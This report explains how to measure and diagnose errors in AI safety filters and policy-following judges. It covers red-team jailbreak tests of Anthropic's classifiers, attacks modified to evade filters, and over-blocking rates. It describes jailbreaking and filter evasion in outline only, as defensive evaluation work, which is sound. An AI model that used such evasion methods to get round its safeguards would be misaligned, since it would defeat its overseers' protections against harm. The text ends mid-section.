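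In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a family of filters in a similar way. Their 10,939 training examples are mostly records of AI agents at work, paired with policies of 1 to 100 rules. In some examples, they kept the record and changed a permission, threshold or exception in the policy. In others, they kept the policy and changed a fact, such as whether the agent had authorisation or whether it carried out or refused a request. They also shuffled and renumbered rules, and added relevant rules that the agent had not broken, to teach the filters which changes shouldn't matter.

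On AdaGuard's own test of 1,000 examples held back from training, the largest model, AdaGuard-8B, gave the right safe/unsafe verdict 89.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for GPT-5.2 and 64.1% for DynaGuard-8B. AdaGuard-8B named the exact set of broken rules 77.1% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 52.7% of the time. (These exact-set figures aren't comparable with the ones from *SafePyramid*, because half of the examples break no rule.) On DynaBench, a test from the makers of DynaGuard, GPT-5.2 got 83.1% of the verdicts right, DynaGuard-8B 80.1% and AdaGuard-8B 76.8%. Each specialised model therefore beat the other on its own makers' examples.

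These results don't isolate the effect of training on edited policies, though it may well be a good idea. Feng and colleagues did not train a version without the edited examples, and they say such experiments are still needed to find out which of their choices produced the gains.

A test of edits also needs cases where the verdict should stay the same, because a filter can get every changed verdict right and still make mistakes on the others. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, built a small classifier that takes its rules from an editable policy, then edited rules such as who may receive data and how long a company may keep it. They tested it on 30 cases where the edit should change the verdict and 30 where it should not. The classifier has one output for compliance with the rule and another for general safety. The compliance output was right both before and after the edit in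 21 of the 30 changed cases and all 30 unchanged ones. The safety output got all 30 changed cases right but only 24 of the unchanged ones, because it kept flagging six cases of keeping data for 14 days, which the rules allowed.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test for image filters, presents the same image under two policies that call for opposite verdicts and gives the filter credit only if it is right both times. A filter that always gives the same answer would be right on half of the individual verdicts but get no credit.

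An edit can also change a model's explanation without changing its verdict. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes an audit of eight language models and moderation systems on posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. The same word can be an insult or an expression of pride, so the audit used examples labelled by members of those communities. Giving the models explicit definitions changed how they justified their verdicts more than it changed the verdicts. If the teacher adds a definition of "dangerous" and the filter starts quoting it, the school still has to compare verdicts from before and after the edit to see whether they changed.

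### Rewording the policy

The teacher's exception comes at the end of Rule 2. The rule could instead begin by saying that students may have instructions for a course experiment they are doing in class, and then say that the filter blocks all other instructions for making dangerous substances. Both versions allow and forbid the same things, so the filter should give the same verdicts under both.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using language models as judges. A judge reads a written policy and a transcript of what an AI agent did, then decides whether the agent behaved safely. Researchers mostly use judges like these to score agents in safety tests. The policy in the main experiment had six criteria, including whether the agent helped with illegal activity and whether it shared a user's data without authorisation.

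Weng and colleagues reworded the policy by rearranging the grammar, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. For example, one clause reads that an agent "must not share private information without verified authorization". With the exception first, it reads that sharing private information is acceptable once someone has verified the authorisation, and is otherwise a violation.

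Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points: the strength of the obligation, the conduct it covers, its exceptions, who has the burden of proof, what to do in doubtful cases, and how serious the conduct has to be. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six unchanged. About 97% passed the first time, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

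Whether two wordings are equivalent is still a matter of judgment. In the researchers' example of a synonym rewrite, "private information" becomes "confidential data" and "authorization" becomes "consent". A manager can authorise the release of data without the consent of the person it describes, so a lawyer might not accept the substitution. But synonyms caused fewer excess flips than the other two kinds of rewrite in all five judges, so loose synonyms can't explain the main results.

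A second complication is jitter, the rate at which verdicts differ when the identical check is run again. Models can disagree with themselves even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from their output. Some verdicts would therefore flip after a rewrite even if the wording made no difference. Weng and colleagues subtract this background rate:

excess flips = flip rate − jitter

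The flip rate is the share of transcripts whose verdict changes when the rewrite replaces the original policy. The researchers measured jitter by running each check three times with the original policy and comparing each pair of verdicts. If one verdict differs from the other two, two of the three pairs disagree.

DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 200 transcripts, and the other counts here are worked back from the published rates. Its jitter of 5.0% is what we would see if 15 transcripts had one odd verdict out of three, because 15 × 2/3 = 10, and 10 out of 200 is 5.0%. After the exceptions moved, about 28 verdicts flipped, or 14.1%. The excess is 14.1% − 5.0% = 9.1%, so moving the exceptions accounts for about 18 flips. With only 200 transcripts this estimate is rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from 3.2% to 14.6%.

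The subtraction may remove slightly too much. Weng and colleagues use the majority of the three original verdicts as their reference, which is steadier than a single run. A judge that was merely noisy would therefore disagree with the reference a little less often than two single runs disagree with each other, so its excess could be negative.

The last column of the table below comes from a companion test, in which Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. The strict policy treats any sharing of data as unsafe unless the user has approved that exact recipient. The lenient one treats sharing as unsafe only if there is clear evidence that the user had not authorised it, or if there is significant harm. The verdicts should change when the policy does. This test is needed because a judge that ignored the policy would have no excess flips and look perfectly reliable.

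| Judge | Jitter | Excess: grammar | Excess: synonyms | Excess: moved exceptions | Flips, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

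Moving the exceptions caused the most excess flips in three of the four smaller judges, though the effect for GPT-5.4-mini was too small to distinguish from zero. The fourth, Gemini 3 Flash, was more sensitive to rearranged grammar. Between 6% and 10% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts flipped after each kind of rewrite, but nearly as many flipped when nothing had changed, which is why the correction for jitter matters.

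In one transcript, an agent republished material from a public-health website on a blog. DeepSeek classified this as safe in all three runs with the original policy, and again after the policy's grammar changed. When the policy's exceptions were moved to the front, it classified the same behaviour as unsafe, on the grounds that the agent had not verified its authorisation to use copyrighted text. But the policy's clause about authorisation concerned private information, and the website was public.

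All five judges responded to the stricter and more lenient policies in the right direction. Of the 516 verdicts that flipped, 515 went from unsafe to safe. So these models take the content of the policy into account.

Switching from strict to lenient flipped several times as many verdicts as any rewording, so Weng and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the judges react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones and can't tell them apart. The claim holds up better for small changes in meaning. When the researchers softened "must not" to "should avoid", all four smaller judges had fewer excess flips than when the exceptions were moved, although for Gemini the difference was only half a point. Someone who saw only the number of flips could not tell whether the teacher had softened a rule or just moved a clause.

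Even text with no bearing on the rules can change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to the policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts flipped. Subtracting each judge's jitter, as measured in the main experiment, from these raw figures leaves roughly 4 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3 for Claude Haiku, 1 for Gemini and nothing for DeepSeek. But most flips went from safe to unsafe, perhaps because the notes made the policy look more official. A company that numbers its policy versions might want to leave the numbers out of the prompt.

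The most capable judge, a flagship OpenAI model called GPT-5.6-sol, did best. It showed no excess flips for any of the equivalent rewrites and still responded strongly to the lenient policy. But Weng and colleagues classed 31% of its flips as unreasonable, meaning that they followed an equivalent rewrite and occurred on clear-cut transcripts, where human labels under a strict and a lenient standard agree.

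The 31% is a share of all flips, so it includes jitter, and it depends on the mix of cases. Three of the five kinds of rewrite in the experiment were equivalent, and about two-thirds of the transcripts in this part of the analysis were clear-cut, so roughly 40% of random flips would be classed as "unreasonable". GPT-5.6-sol's figure is therefore compatible with ordinary jitter. Jitter in clear cases is still a defect, because they should get the same verdict every time, but rewording the policy more carefully wouldn't fix it.

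### From agent transcripts to live filters

Weng and colleagues' judges assessed complete transcripts of agents' actions, whereas a live filter usually checks a single request or answer, sometimes before the answer is finished. A live filter is also often a smaller model trained for that job. The study included more borderline cases than usual, while the tutor would mostly get easy questions. Of its 500 transcripts, 300 came from a collection in which the strict and lenient human labels disagree about 10% of the time, but the researchers chose them so that the labels disagreed on half. The extra borderline cases limit the comparison only partly, since all four smaller judges still had excess flips on the clear-cut transcripts, at rates between 2.7% and 6.5%.

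The limited evidence on content filters supports the same conclusion but is less carefully controlled. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested how paraphrasing the instructions affected small, older models acting as content moderators. On XSTest, a set of prompts designed to catch excessive caution, the false-alarm rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97% to 49%. The rates of two other models barely changed, from 21% to 24% and from 34% to 35%. Nobody certified the paraphrases as equivalent the way Weng and colleagues did.

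*Safety-Flag* also reports the effect of swapping the letters that stand for "flag" and "do not flag", which does not change the policy. On a set of ethical questions, the swap raised the share of violations that Gemma-2-9B missed from 6% to 46%. A school that tests only its policy text could easily overlook this kind of change in the prompt template.

*LPG*'s experiment with shuffled rules is closer to a live filter because it used models built for filtering as well as general ones. The verdicts changed often, but the figures given earlier include any random variation in the models' answers. The original order was not always the best. GuardReasoner-3B, a filter that reasons before it answers, was right 61% of the time with the original order and 67% with the others.

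If the school used a classifier trained on examples, it would have to train a separate classifier on each version of the text to run the same comparison. That would take far more work than changing a prompt, and differences between the two training runs would add noise.

*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes avoiding the wording problem by taking the policy text out of the decision. Its system stores past cases with their labels, finds the ones most similar to the new content and counts their labels as votes. When the policy changes, people update the labels on the affected cases. Rewording the policy therefore has no effect by itself, but someone has to work out which old cases a new sentence affects.

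Unreadable verdicts are a more practical problem. Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed output in 153 of 735 comparisons between the original policy and an equivalent rewrite. The table excludes these comparisons. Counting them all as flips would raise Gemini's average excess from 7.6% to 26.6%. A live filter must still allow or block the message, so its developer needs to decide in advance which it will do when a verdict is unreadable.

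A model from the table also may not be as stable with the tutor's rules. When Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest average excess among the four smaller judges (1.1%) to the largest (6.1%), while Claude Haiku went from 3.6% to 0.5%. The school would have to run the test on its own policy, and again before releasing a new version.

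## How are a filter's error rates measured when the specification is prose?

Suppose the school runs 1,000 student questions through its filter, and the filter blocks 40. The block rate is 4%, but to find the error rate, someone has to decide which of the 40 blocked questions the policy permits and which of the other 960 it prohibits.

Software testers call the source of the right answer a test oracle. For the app that blocks call centres, the oracle is the list of numbers, so a program can check a million calls overnight. The tutor's policy has no such list, so its oracle is a person, or a model standing in for one, who reads the question and the four rules and reaches a verdict. This creates the test-oracle problem, in which the verdict used to check the filter may be as uncertain as the filter's own. If the teacher hasn't decided what to do about the darkroom bottles, the filter's verdict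 on them is neither right nor wrong, and the school can't count it as either.

Comparing the filter with another filter doesn't establish its error rate, since both may be wrong. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that Uber runs on its customer-facing AI agents. They track how often the filter blocks and how often a new version disagrees with the old one, but they treat these figures only as leads to investigate. To measure an error rate, they require examples with known labels or an independently judged sample.

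### One set of verdicts, two false-block rates

Pal and colleagues also built a benchmark called PAGE, which shows how much the labels matter. It contains 2,180 messages to and from four AI assistants for office work, Slack, banking and travel. Each assistant has an allowlist of things it may do. Some messages are benign, some are attacks, and some are harmless but outside the assistant's job, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking assistant. Another 180 "mixed" messages combine a permitted request with one that the assistant should refuse. For example, a customer might ask the travel assistant to book a flight and share another customer's itinerary.

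The filter blocked 92.2% of the mixed messages, or 166 of the 180. Pal and colleagues scored these verdicts under both possible labels (some counts below are worked back from their percentages):

| | Mixed messages left out | Mixed messages should be blocked | Mixed messages should be allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the policy permits | 1,004 | 1,004 | 1,184 |
| Permitted messages that the filter blocked | 36 | 36 | 202 |
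| False-block rate | 3.6% | 3.6% | 17.1% |
| Accuracy | 95.9% | 95.6% | 88.6% |

The filter's verdicts are the same in the last two columns. The false-block rate rises from 3.6% to 17.1% only because 166 blocks that were counted as correct are now counted as errors.

Pal and colleagues observe that the filter treats mixed messages as policy violations, which fits a strict reading of the allowlist. The filter's behavior isn't evidence that the strict label is correct, and their own summary of the benchmark includes the mixed messages in its count of 1,184 allowed messages.

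The tutor could easily face the same choice. Suppose a student asks why salt dissolves in water and, in the same message, where to buy a restricted chemical. Blocking the message withholds an explanation that Rule 1 allows, but allowing it risks an answer that Rule 3 prohibits. If the tutor can answer the first half and decline the second, neither label describes the best outcome. The teacher could settle this by adding a sentence to the policy, such as "If any part of a message breaks a rule, block the whole message." It would be best to add it before the test, because afterwards the school might be tempted to choose the label that makes its filter look better.

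PAGE takes its labels from the same allowlists that the filter enforces. That keeps the labels consistent with the policy, but the benchmark can't detect a mistake in an allowlist. If the banking assistant's list leaves out something customers reasonably need, PAGE will count refusing to help with it as correct.

### Deriving labels from written policies

Judging every example by hand is slow, so some researchers use a policy to generate examples that come with labels. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, collected more than 150 published policies, including social media rules, guidance for lawyers and the EU's AI Act. They had a language model break these down into over 1,000 rules, each about one kind of conduct. For each rule, they had a model with few safety restrictions write content that violates it. They then typically prompted a model for a safe version with as few changes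 as possible, keeping the sensitive subject but giving the text a harmless purpose, such as education or defence.

The labels come from these instructions. Text that a model wrote to break a rule is labeled unsafe, and the edited version is labeled safe. Kang and colleagues produced over 100,000 examples this way, and the close pairs are a good test of whether a filter reacts to a topic or to what someone wants to do. But a label is correct only if the model did what it was told. If the edited version still contains harmful instructions, a filter is right to block it, but the benchmark counts a false block. For finance and law, Kang and colleagues also had a model reword the malicious requests to make their aim less explicit, and kept the "unsafe" label. The benchmark may then penalize a filter for missing an intention that is barely visible in the text.

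As with ToxicChat, a filter can score poorly on the benchmark because it enforces a different policy. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the unsafe cybersecurity examples but only 3% of those based on the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The 3% rate is probably due at least partly to what Meta designed the model to catch, but it still matters to a company that needs to enforce the GDPR.

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to 17 laws, bills and guidelines in their original languages and adds a check on the labels. Five language models each read an example and the rule it concerns, then answer "safe", "unsafe" or "ambiguous". An example stays in the benchmark only if at least four of the five agree that it is safe or that it is unsafe.

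To find out whether people share these judgments, Zhao and colleagues showed each of 1,040 sampled examples to ten paid annotators. Individual annotators agreed with the label 81.6% of the time. Agreement was 88.1% on the simplest requests but only 72.6% on chatbot answers designed to fall close to the boundary of a rule. The majority view of the ten annotators matched the label for 82.7% of those answers.

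The task required no legal expertise, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the label is wrong, but it does make scores on the borderline answers hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues report that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 44% of the unsafe answers, even though it received the relevant rule each time. The other 56% may include both serious misses and answers that most people would also have let through.

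Discarding the examples on which models disagree makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the cases where the policy is least clear. The five models might well disagree about the tutor's hydrogen question, which would keep it out of the benchmark even though the school's filter still has to classify it.

Agreement between models doesn't establish what a policy's author meant, either. All five models might read the original exception in Rule 2 as covering a student at home, even if the teacher didn't mean it to. Each label also covers only one rule, so a request that complies with that rule may break another. Some of the rules come from draft bills in Brazil and Turkey, but Zhao and colleagues note that their labels concern consistency with a stated rule, not whether a company meets its legal obligations.

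### When harmful requests are rare

Even with perfect labels, a benchmark score can misrepresent how a filter performs in daily use, because benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of harmful content than ordinary traffic does. Kang and colleagues deliberately balanced safe and unsafe examples, whereas nearly every question in a school will be harmless.

Imagine a service that receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. (These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.)

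| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | about 5,000 | about 5,095 |
| Let through | 5 | about 994,900 | about 994,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,095 blocked requests are harmful, which is 1.9%, or about 2%. In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and b the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then

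harmful share of blocked requests = (h × c) / (h × c + (1 − h) × b)

Catching all 100 harmful requests would barely change the share of blocked requests that are harmful, since 100 out of 5,100 is still about 2%. Cutting the false-block rate from 0.5% to 0.05% instead would raise that share to 16%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because this filter is right 99.5% of the time, while a filter that never blocked anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

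The effect is even larger for a weaker filter. On the social media part of POLY-GUARD, the filters averaged a precision of 70% and a recall of 48%. A filter with those scores on a balanced test wrongly flags about 20% of safe examples. On the million requests above, it would block about 204,000 harmless ones and catch 48 harmful ones, so its precision would fall from 70% to about 0.02%.

A filter can be worth using even if 98% of its flags are false alarms. If the 95 harmful requests could lead to deaths and a false block only delays a student by a minute, the school may accept 5,000 false blocks. But it shouldn't ban a student over a single flag, because that flag is very likely to be wrong.

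Misses are also hard to find because harmful requests are rare. Only about one in 200,000 of the requests the filter let through is harmful. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would almost certainly find none and would learn almost nothing about the miss rate. Testers usually have to write harmful requests themselves to measure it.

### No misses in 300 tests

Say the school writes 300 prohibited requests, and the filter blocks every one. Its observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher, because a filter that occasionally misses a request can still block all 300 by chance.

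If the filter misses a share p of such requests, the chance that it blocks 300 in a row is (1 − p)^300. To get a 95% upper bound on the miss rate, we look for the value of p that would make this result just 5% likely:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The upper bound is therefore about 1%. As a check, a filter with a miss rate of exactly 1% would go 300 tests without a miss with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%. When there are no misses, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so the school would need about 3,000 tests without a miss to lower it to 0.1%.

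The calculation assumes the tests are independent. If the school wrote ten requests and had a model paraphrase each one 30 times, it might learn little more from the 300 results than from ten. With ten independent tests and no misses, the upper bound is 26%. Test sets built from templates have this weakness to some degree, including the 582 messages in PAGE that software assembled by filling in blanks.

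The bound also applies only to requests like the ones tested. If the teacher wrote all 300 in plain English, the result doesn't cover requests in Turkish or disguised requests. An attacker can look for a kind of request that the filter misses and send only that, so a filter that misses 1% of the teacher's requests could miss all of the attacker's.

### The 2025 tests of Constitutional Classifiers

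Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers with both human attackers and machine-written prompts. The results are easy to mix up because they come from different versions:

| Version | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Invited attackers, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Prototype | Ordinary Claude traffic | About 44% refused |
| Later version | 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts | Success rate cut from 86% to 4.4% |
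| Later version | 5,000 ordinary Claude conversations | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
| Public demo | Open challenge lasting a week | Four participants cleared every level, one with a universal jailbreak |

A universal jailbreak makes a model give prohibited help across a whole class of requests. Anthropic concentrates on these because a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions.

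The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. An answer counted as a success if it had half the detail of one from an unrestricted model. None of the 113 submitted reports contained a jailbreak that succeeded on all ten questions. At full detail, the best participant got six answers by combining several attempts. Anthropic used usage logs and participants' own reports to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It reports "over 3,000 hours" based on the lower bound.

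This is strong evidence that the prototype was hard to get past, but a filter that blocked everything would also have passed. The prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, a rate Anthropic called impractical.

The oracle problem also arose in this test, since someone had to decide which answers were harmful. Anthropic used a language model that compared each answer with a list of expected details. Anthropic then read the most successful reports and concluded that participants had mostly exploited weaknesses in this grading rather than defeated the classifiers. It traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software error that let through some text the output classifier had flagged. Anthropic didn't count this against the classifiers, which is fair when measuring how well they recognise harmful text, but the error still counts as a failure when judging whether the whole system is safe.

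The later version, which covers chemical weapons, had a jailbreak success rate of 4.4%. Many of the test prompts used techniques that Anthropic had left out of the training data. If the 10,000 tests were independent, the rate would be accurate to within about 0.4 points, but all the prompts targeted the same ten questions, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. These prompts also helped determine the filter's thresholds, which may have lowered the rate slightly. A rate of 4.4% still means about 440 successful jailbreaks. Whether they would add up to a serious risk depends on whether one technique works repeatedly, and Anthropic found none that got answers to all ten questions.

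The 0.38-point rise in refusals amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic describes the rise as not statistically significant, but that does not mean the classifiers blocked nothing extra. The same conversations probably went through the system with and without classifiers. If so, the 19 refusals are a direct count of the classifiers' effect, and a 95% interval for the rate is roughly 0.2% to 0.6%, or 2,000 to 6,000 additional refusals per million conversations.

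In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another borderline. It estimated that the 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. The total for all of the nearly 14,000 users was over 10,000 hours.

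The demo and the prototype withstood attack for a similar number of hours, but this doesn't show that the demo was weaker, because its conditions favored attackers. It had fewer questions, and an automatic grader gave participants feedback as they worked, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they were any good. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have responded to the first signs of success. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Anthropic estimated that running the grader again would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes.

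### Traffic, benchmarks and attackers

To estimate how often its filter will wrongly block students, the school should test it on ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are so rare that almost every block is a false one. In the example with a million requests, counting every block as false gives a rate of 0.51%, when the true rate is 0.50%. The school could therefore get a good estimate without having anyone judge each block. For the same reason, a rise in refusals can stand in for a false-block rate in Anthropic's test. This shortcut would fail on a site where many people ask for prohibited help.

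The test traffic has to resemble the school's own. Anthropic's later classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry conversations from WildChat, compared with a 0.38-point rise on general Claude traffic. They also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test. The rates for a chemistry tutor should be closer to these than to 0.38%, and its best students may see the most false blocks.

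A fixed benchmark is more useful for comparing filters, or two versions of one filter, because each gets the same examples. It is easy to repeat, and it can include harmful requests that would rarely appear in the school's logs. But its score depends on the mix of examples someone chose, so it doesn't predict a filter's error rate in use. It also may not predict how well the filter will resist attackers. Kang and colleagues took unsafe examples that five leading filters had all caught, then modified them with techniques meant to get past filters. Granite Guardian 5B, which had one of the better scores on the ordinary examples, missed 93% of the modified ones on average, while WildGuard missed 20%.

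Adaptive red teaming, in which attackers see the filter's responses and adjust, is the only one of these tests that shows how a filter performs against someone trying to beat it. Its result is better read as an amount of effort than as an error rate. A result such as "no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours" depends on who the attackers were, what they stood to gain and how much feedback they got. The zero-failure calculation can't convert it into a miss rate, because the attempts were neither independent nor randomly sampled. Anthropic's participants also earned their reward once an answer reached half the detail of an unrestricted one, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

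Saving successful attacks and rerunning them is sensible, but it turns them into a fixed benchmark. Anthropic reran a tenth of the prompts from its human test on improved classifiers, which refused only about 1.7% of ordinary traffic and stopped more of these attacks than the prototype had. But Anthropic acknowledges that the people who wrote the prompts had been trying to beat the prototype, and that nobody had yet tried to beat the improved classifiers.

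## How is a filter failure diagnosed and ranked?

When a test or a complaint turns up a wrong verdict, the school has to work out what to repair. Rewriting a rule won't help if the model ignores that rule, and a better model won't help if the software never sends it the message. Most failures have one of five causes:

| Cause | Example from the chemistry tutor | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The policy omits the case | No rule covers getting rid of old darkroom chemicals | Decide the case, add a rule and choose a default for other gaps |
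| The policy is ambiguous or contradicts itself | The original exception in Rule 2 might or might not cover a home experiment | Reword the sentence, or rank the conflicting rules |
| The policy is clear but the classifier misapplies it | The filter picks up the words "in class" and allows an experiment at home | Retrain or replace the classifier, or change its prompt template |
| The threshold or safety margin is set badly | Ordinary questions about acids score just over the threshold | Move the threshold, after checking the effect on other traffic |
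| The filter never saw the content, or the software didn't enforce the verdict | The filter flags an answer and the student sees it anyway | Fix the software around the filter |

The last cause is easy to forget when people are arguing about the policy. This happened at Anthropic in 2025, when a software error let through text that its classifier had correctly flagged.

### Finding the cause

The school can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. It should start by rerunning the check with the same message, policy text, model, template, threshold and settings. Some wrong verdicts are just random variation, which is no reason to rewrite a policy. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defences against jailbreaks, used a language model to judge whether attacks had succeeded. When the model judged the identical prompt twice, its verdicts disagreed 4.7%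 of the time. Ten reruns will usually reveal a message on which the filter's verdict changes often, but they can't rule out rarer errors.

If every rerun gives the right verdict, the original mistake was either a rare filter error or a problem outside the filter, and the school can go straight to the logs.

Otherwise, several people who know the subject should apply the policy to the message independently, without seeing the filter's verdict. Each should answer "allow", "block" or "the policy doesn't cover this", and name the rule they relied on. If they agree with each other but not with the filter, the policy is probably clear and the fault is elsewhere. If they disagree with each other, the wording is ambiguous or two rules conflict, and the rules they named help show where the problem is. If most of them say the policy doesn't cover the message, the policy has a gap. The school needs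 to ask them to apply the text as written, because experienced teachers may agree on a sensible answer that the policy doesn't contain.

The next step is to hold the policy fixed and change the classifier. If another model classifies the message correctly under the same policy, the first one probably misapplied it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two models will disagree about a fair number of messages anyway. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, two different models gave the same verdict on between 78% and 87% of responses, and changing the model altered far more verdicts than rerunning the same one. Trying several models is safer, as is keeping the template and settings the same where possible. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which tests whether guardrails respect the permissions given to AI agents, compared eight setups that differed in templates and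 reasoning settings as well as models, so it doesn't attribute the differences in their scores to the models alone.

The school then holds the classifier fixed and edits one rule. Uber's system suits this experiment because Pal and colleagues keep the policy in use as a frozen copy, so they can edit a separate draft and run the same classifier with it. If a clearer exception corrects the verdict, the wording was at least part of the problem. If the verdict stays the same even after the school deletes the rule that the filter cited, as often happened with the models in *LPG*, further work on that rule probably won't help. Rewording the rule without changing its meaning is a useful control. If that edit also flips the verdict, the filter is reacting to the phrasing, and the clearer exception may have worked by luck.

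The last step is to check the logs, which should record what the filter received, what it returned and what the software did next. A score just over the threshold suggests the threshold is the problem, while a very high score on harmless content suggests a classifier error. One borderline message isn't a good reason to move a threshold, because doing so would also change the verdicts on other content with similar scores.

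The logs should also record wrong verdicts separately from missing ones. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, if the software can't read a guardrail's response, the test blocks the action and counts the guardrail as unavailable. It counts an explicit "unknown" separately, as an abstention. Without these labels, a garbled response to a harmful request would be counted as a correct block.

A filter with several stages needs a record of each stage's verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that monitors the main model's internal activity and passes on any traffic that seems related to cybersecurity. A trained language model then decides, in combination with the probe's verdict, whether to block the conversation. If the probe missed a request and an engineer tested that request only on the second model, the model might classify it correctly, and the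 engineer might wrongly conclude that the filter was working.

### Two failures at the chemistry tutor

Suppose a student writes, "I mixed two cleaners under the sink and now my eyes sting. What should I do?" The filter, a small model that applies a written policy, blocks the message and cites Rule 2.

The model blocks the message in all ten reruns. Three chemistry teachers each answer "allow" and cite Rule 4, which covers advice on treating an accident, so this is a false block under a clear rule. The school gives the same policy and template to a larger model, which allows the message every time. The school then deletes Rule 2 and tests the original model again. It still blocks the message, and now cites Rule 3, although nobody is trying to buy anything. Apparently the model blocks the message because of its subject and then cites a rule to match. The school also checks the logs and finds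 that the model received the whole message. This model returns only a verdict and a rule number, so there is no score to compare with a threshold.

The school should therefore replace the classifier or train it on examples of students reporting accidents. Adding such an example to the policy would be quicker and is worth trying, but the result of deleting Rule 2 suggests that it won't be enough.

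Now suppose a teacher reads old conversations and finds that the tutor helped a student buy a restricted chemical. The filter blocks that answer in all ten reruns, and the three experts agree that Rule 3 prohibits it. Both the policy and the classifier seem to work, so the school skips the two experiments and opens the logs, which contain no verdict for that answer. The filter had timed out during a busy hour, and somebody had set the software to show the answer if no verdict arrived.

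The school can fix the fault by changing that setting, once it has decided whether the tutor should wait or refuse when the filter is down. Tightening Rule 3 instead would probably have caused new false blocks and left the fault in place.

### The safety margin

Some verdicts that look wrong are deliberate, because the content falls inside a safety margin that the developer chose to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the model's cybersecurity classifiers.

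A lower threshold can make a filter harder to jailbreak. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and harmful requests normally score above 80. If the threshold is 80, an attacker can get a harmful request through by lowering its score from 90 to 70. If the threshold is 50, the filter still blocks that request, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between 50 and 80.

The trick still works on a harmless request that scores 60, because it lowers the score to 40. This counts as a jailbreak because the filter was supposed to block the request, but the attacker gets nothing dangerous from it.

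In another post in July 2026, Anthropic listed what the classifiers should and shouldn't block. They should block prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses). "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. Benign uses, such as debugging, should get through, although some fall inside the margin too.

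The list helps with diagnosis. A penetration tester who gets blocked is objecting to the policy, while someone blocked for scanning public websites is objecting to the size of the safety margin. The policy and the margin can also change separately. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed the policy to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, and also chose a wider margin because the model was more capable.

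### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far past the margin they reach. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous one, but doesn't unblock the behaviour the filter mainly exists to stop. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks that behaviour only for something specific, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of it.

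In June, Anthropic judged that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor. SC Media reported that a public bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, had turned up no universal jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts, and two that worked only on particular tasks.

"Universal" has no fixed meaning, however. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement from a nonprofit that tests AI security, calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A jailbreak that got answers to eight questions out of ten would be universal by FAR.AI's definition but not in Anthropic's 2025 test, which required all ten.

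### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

On June 30, 2026, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

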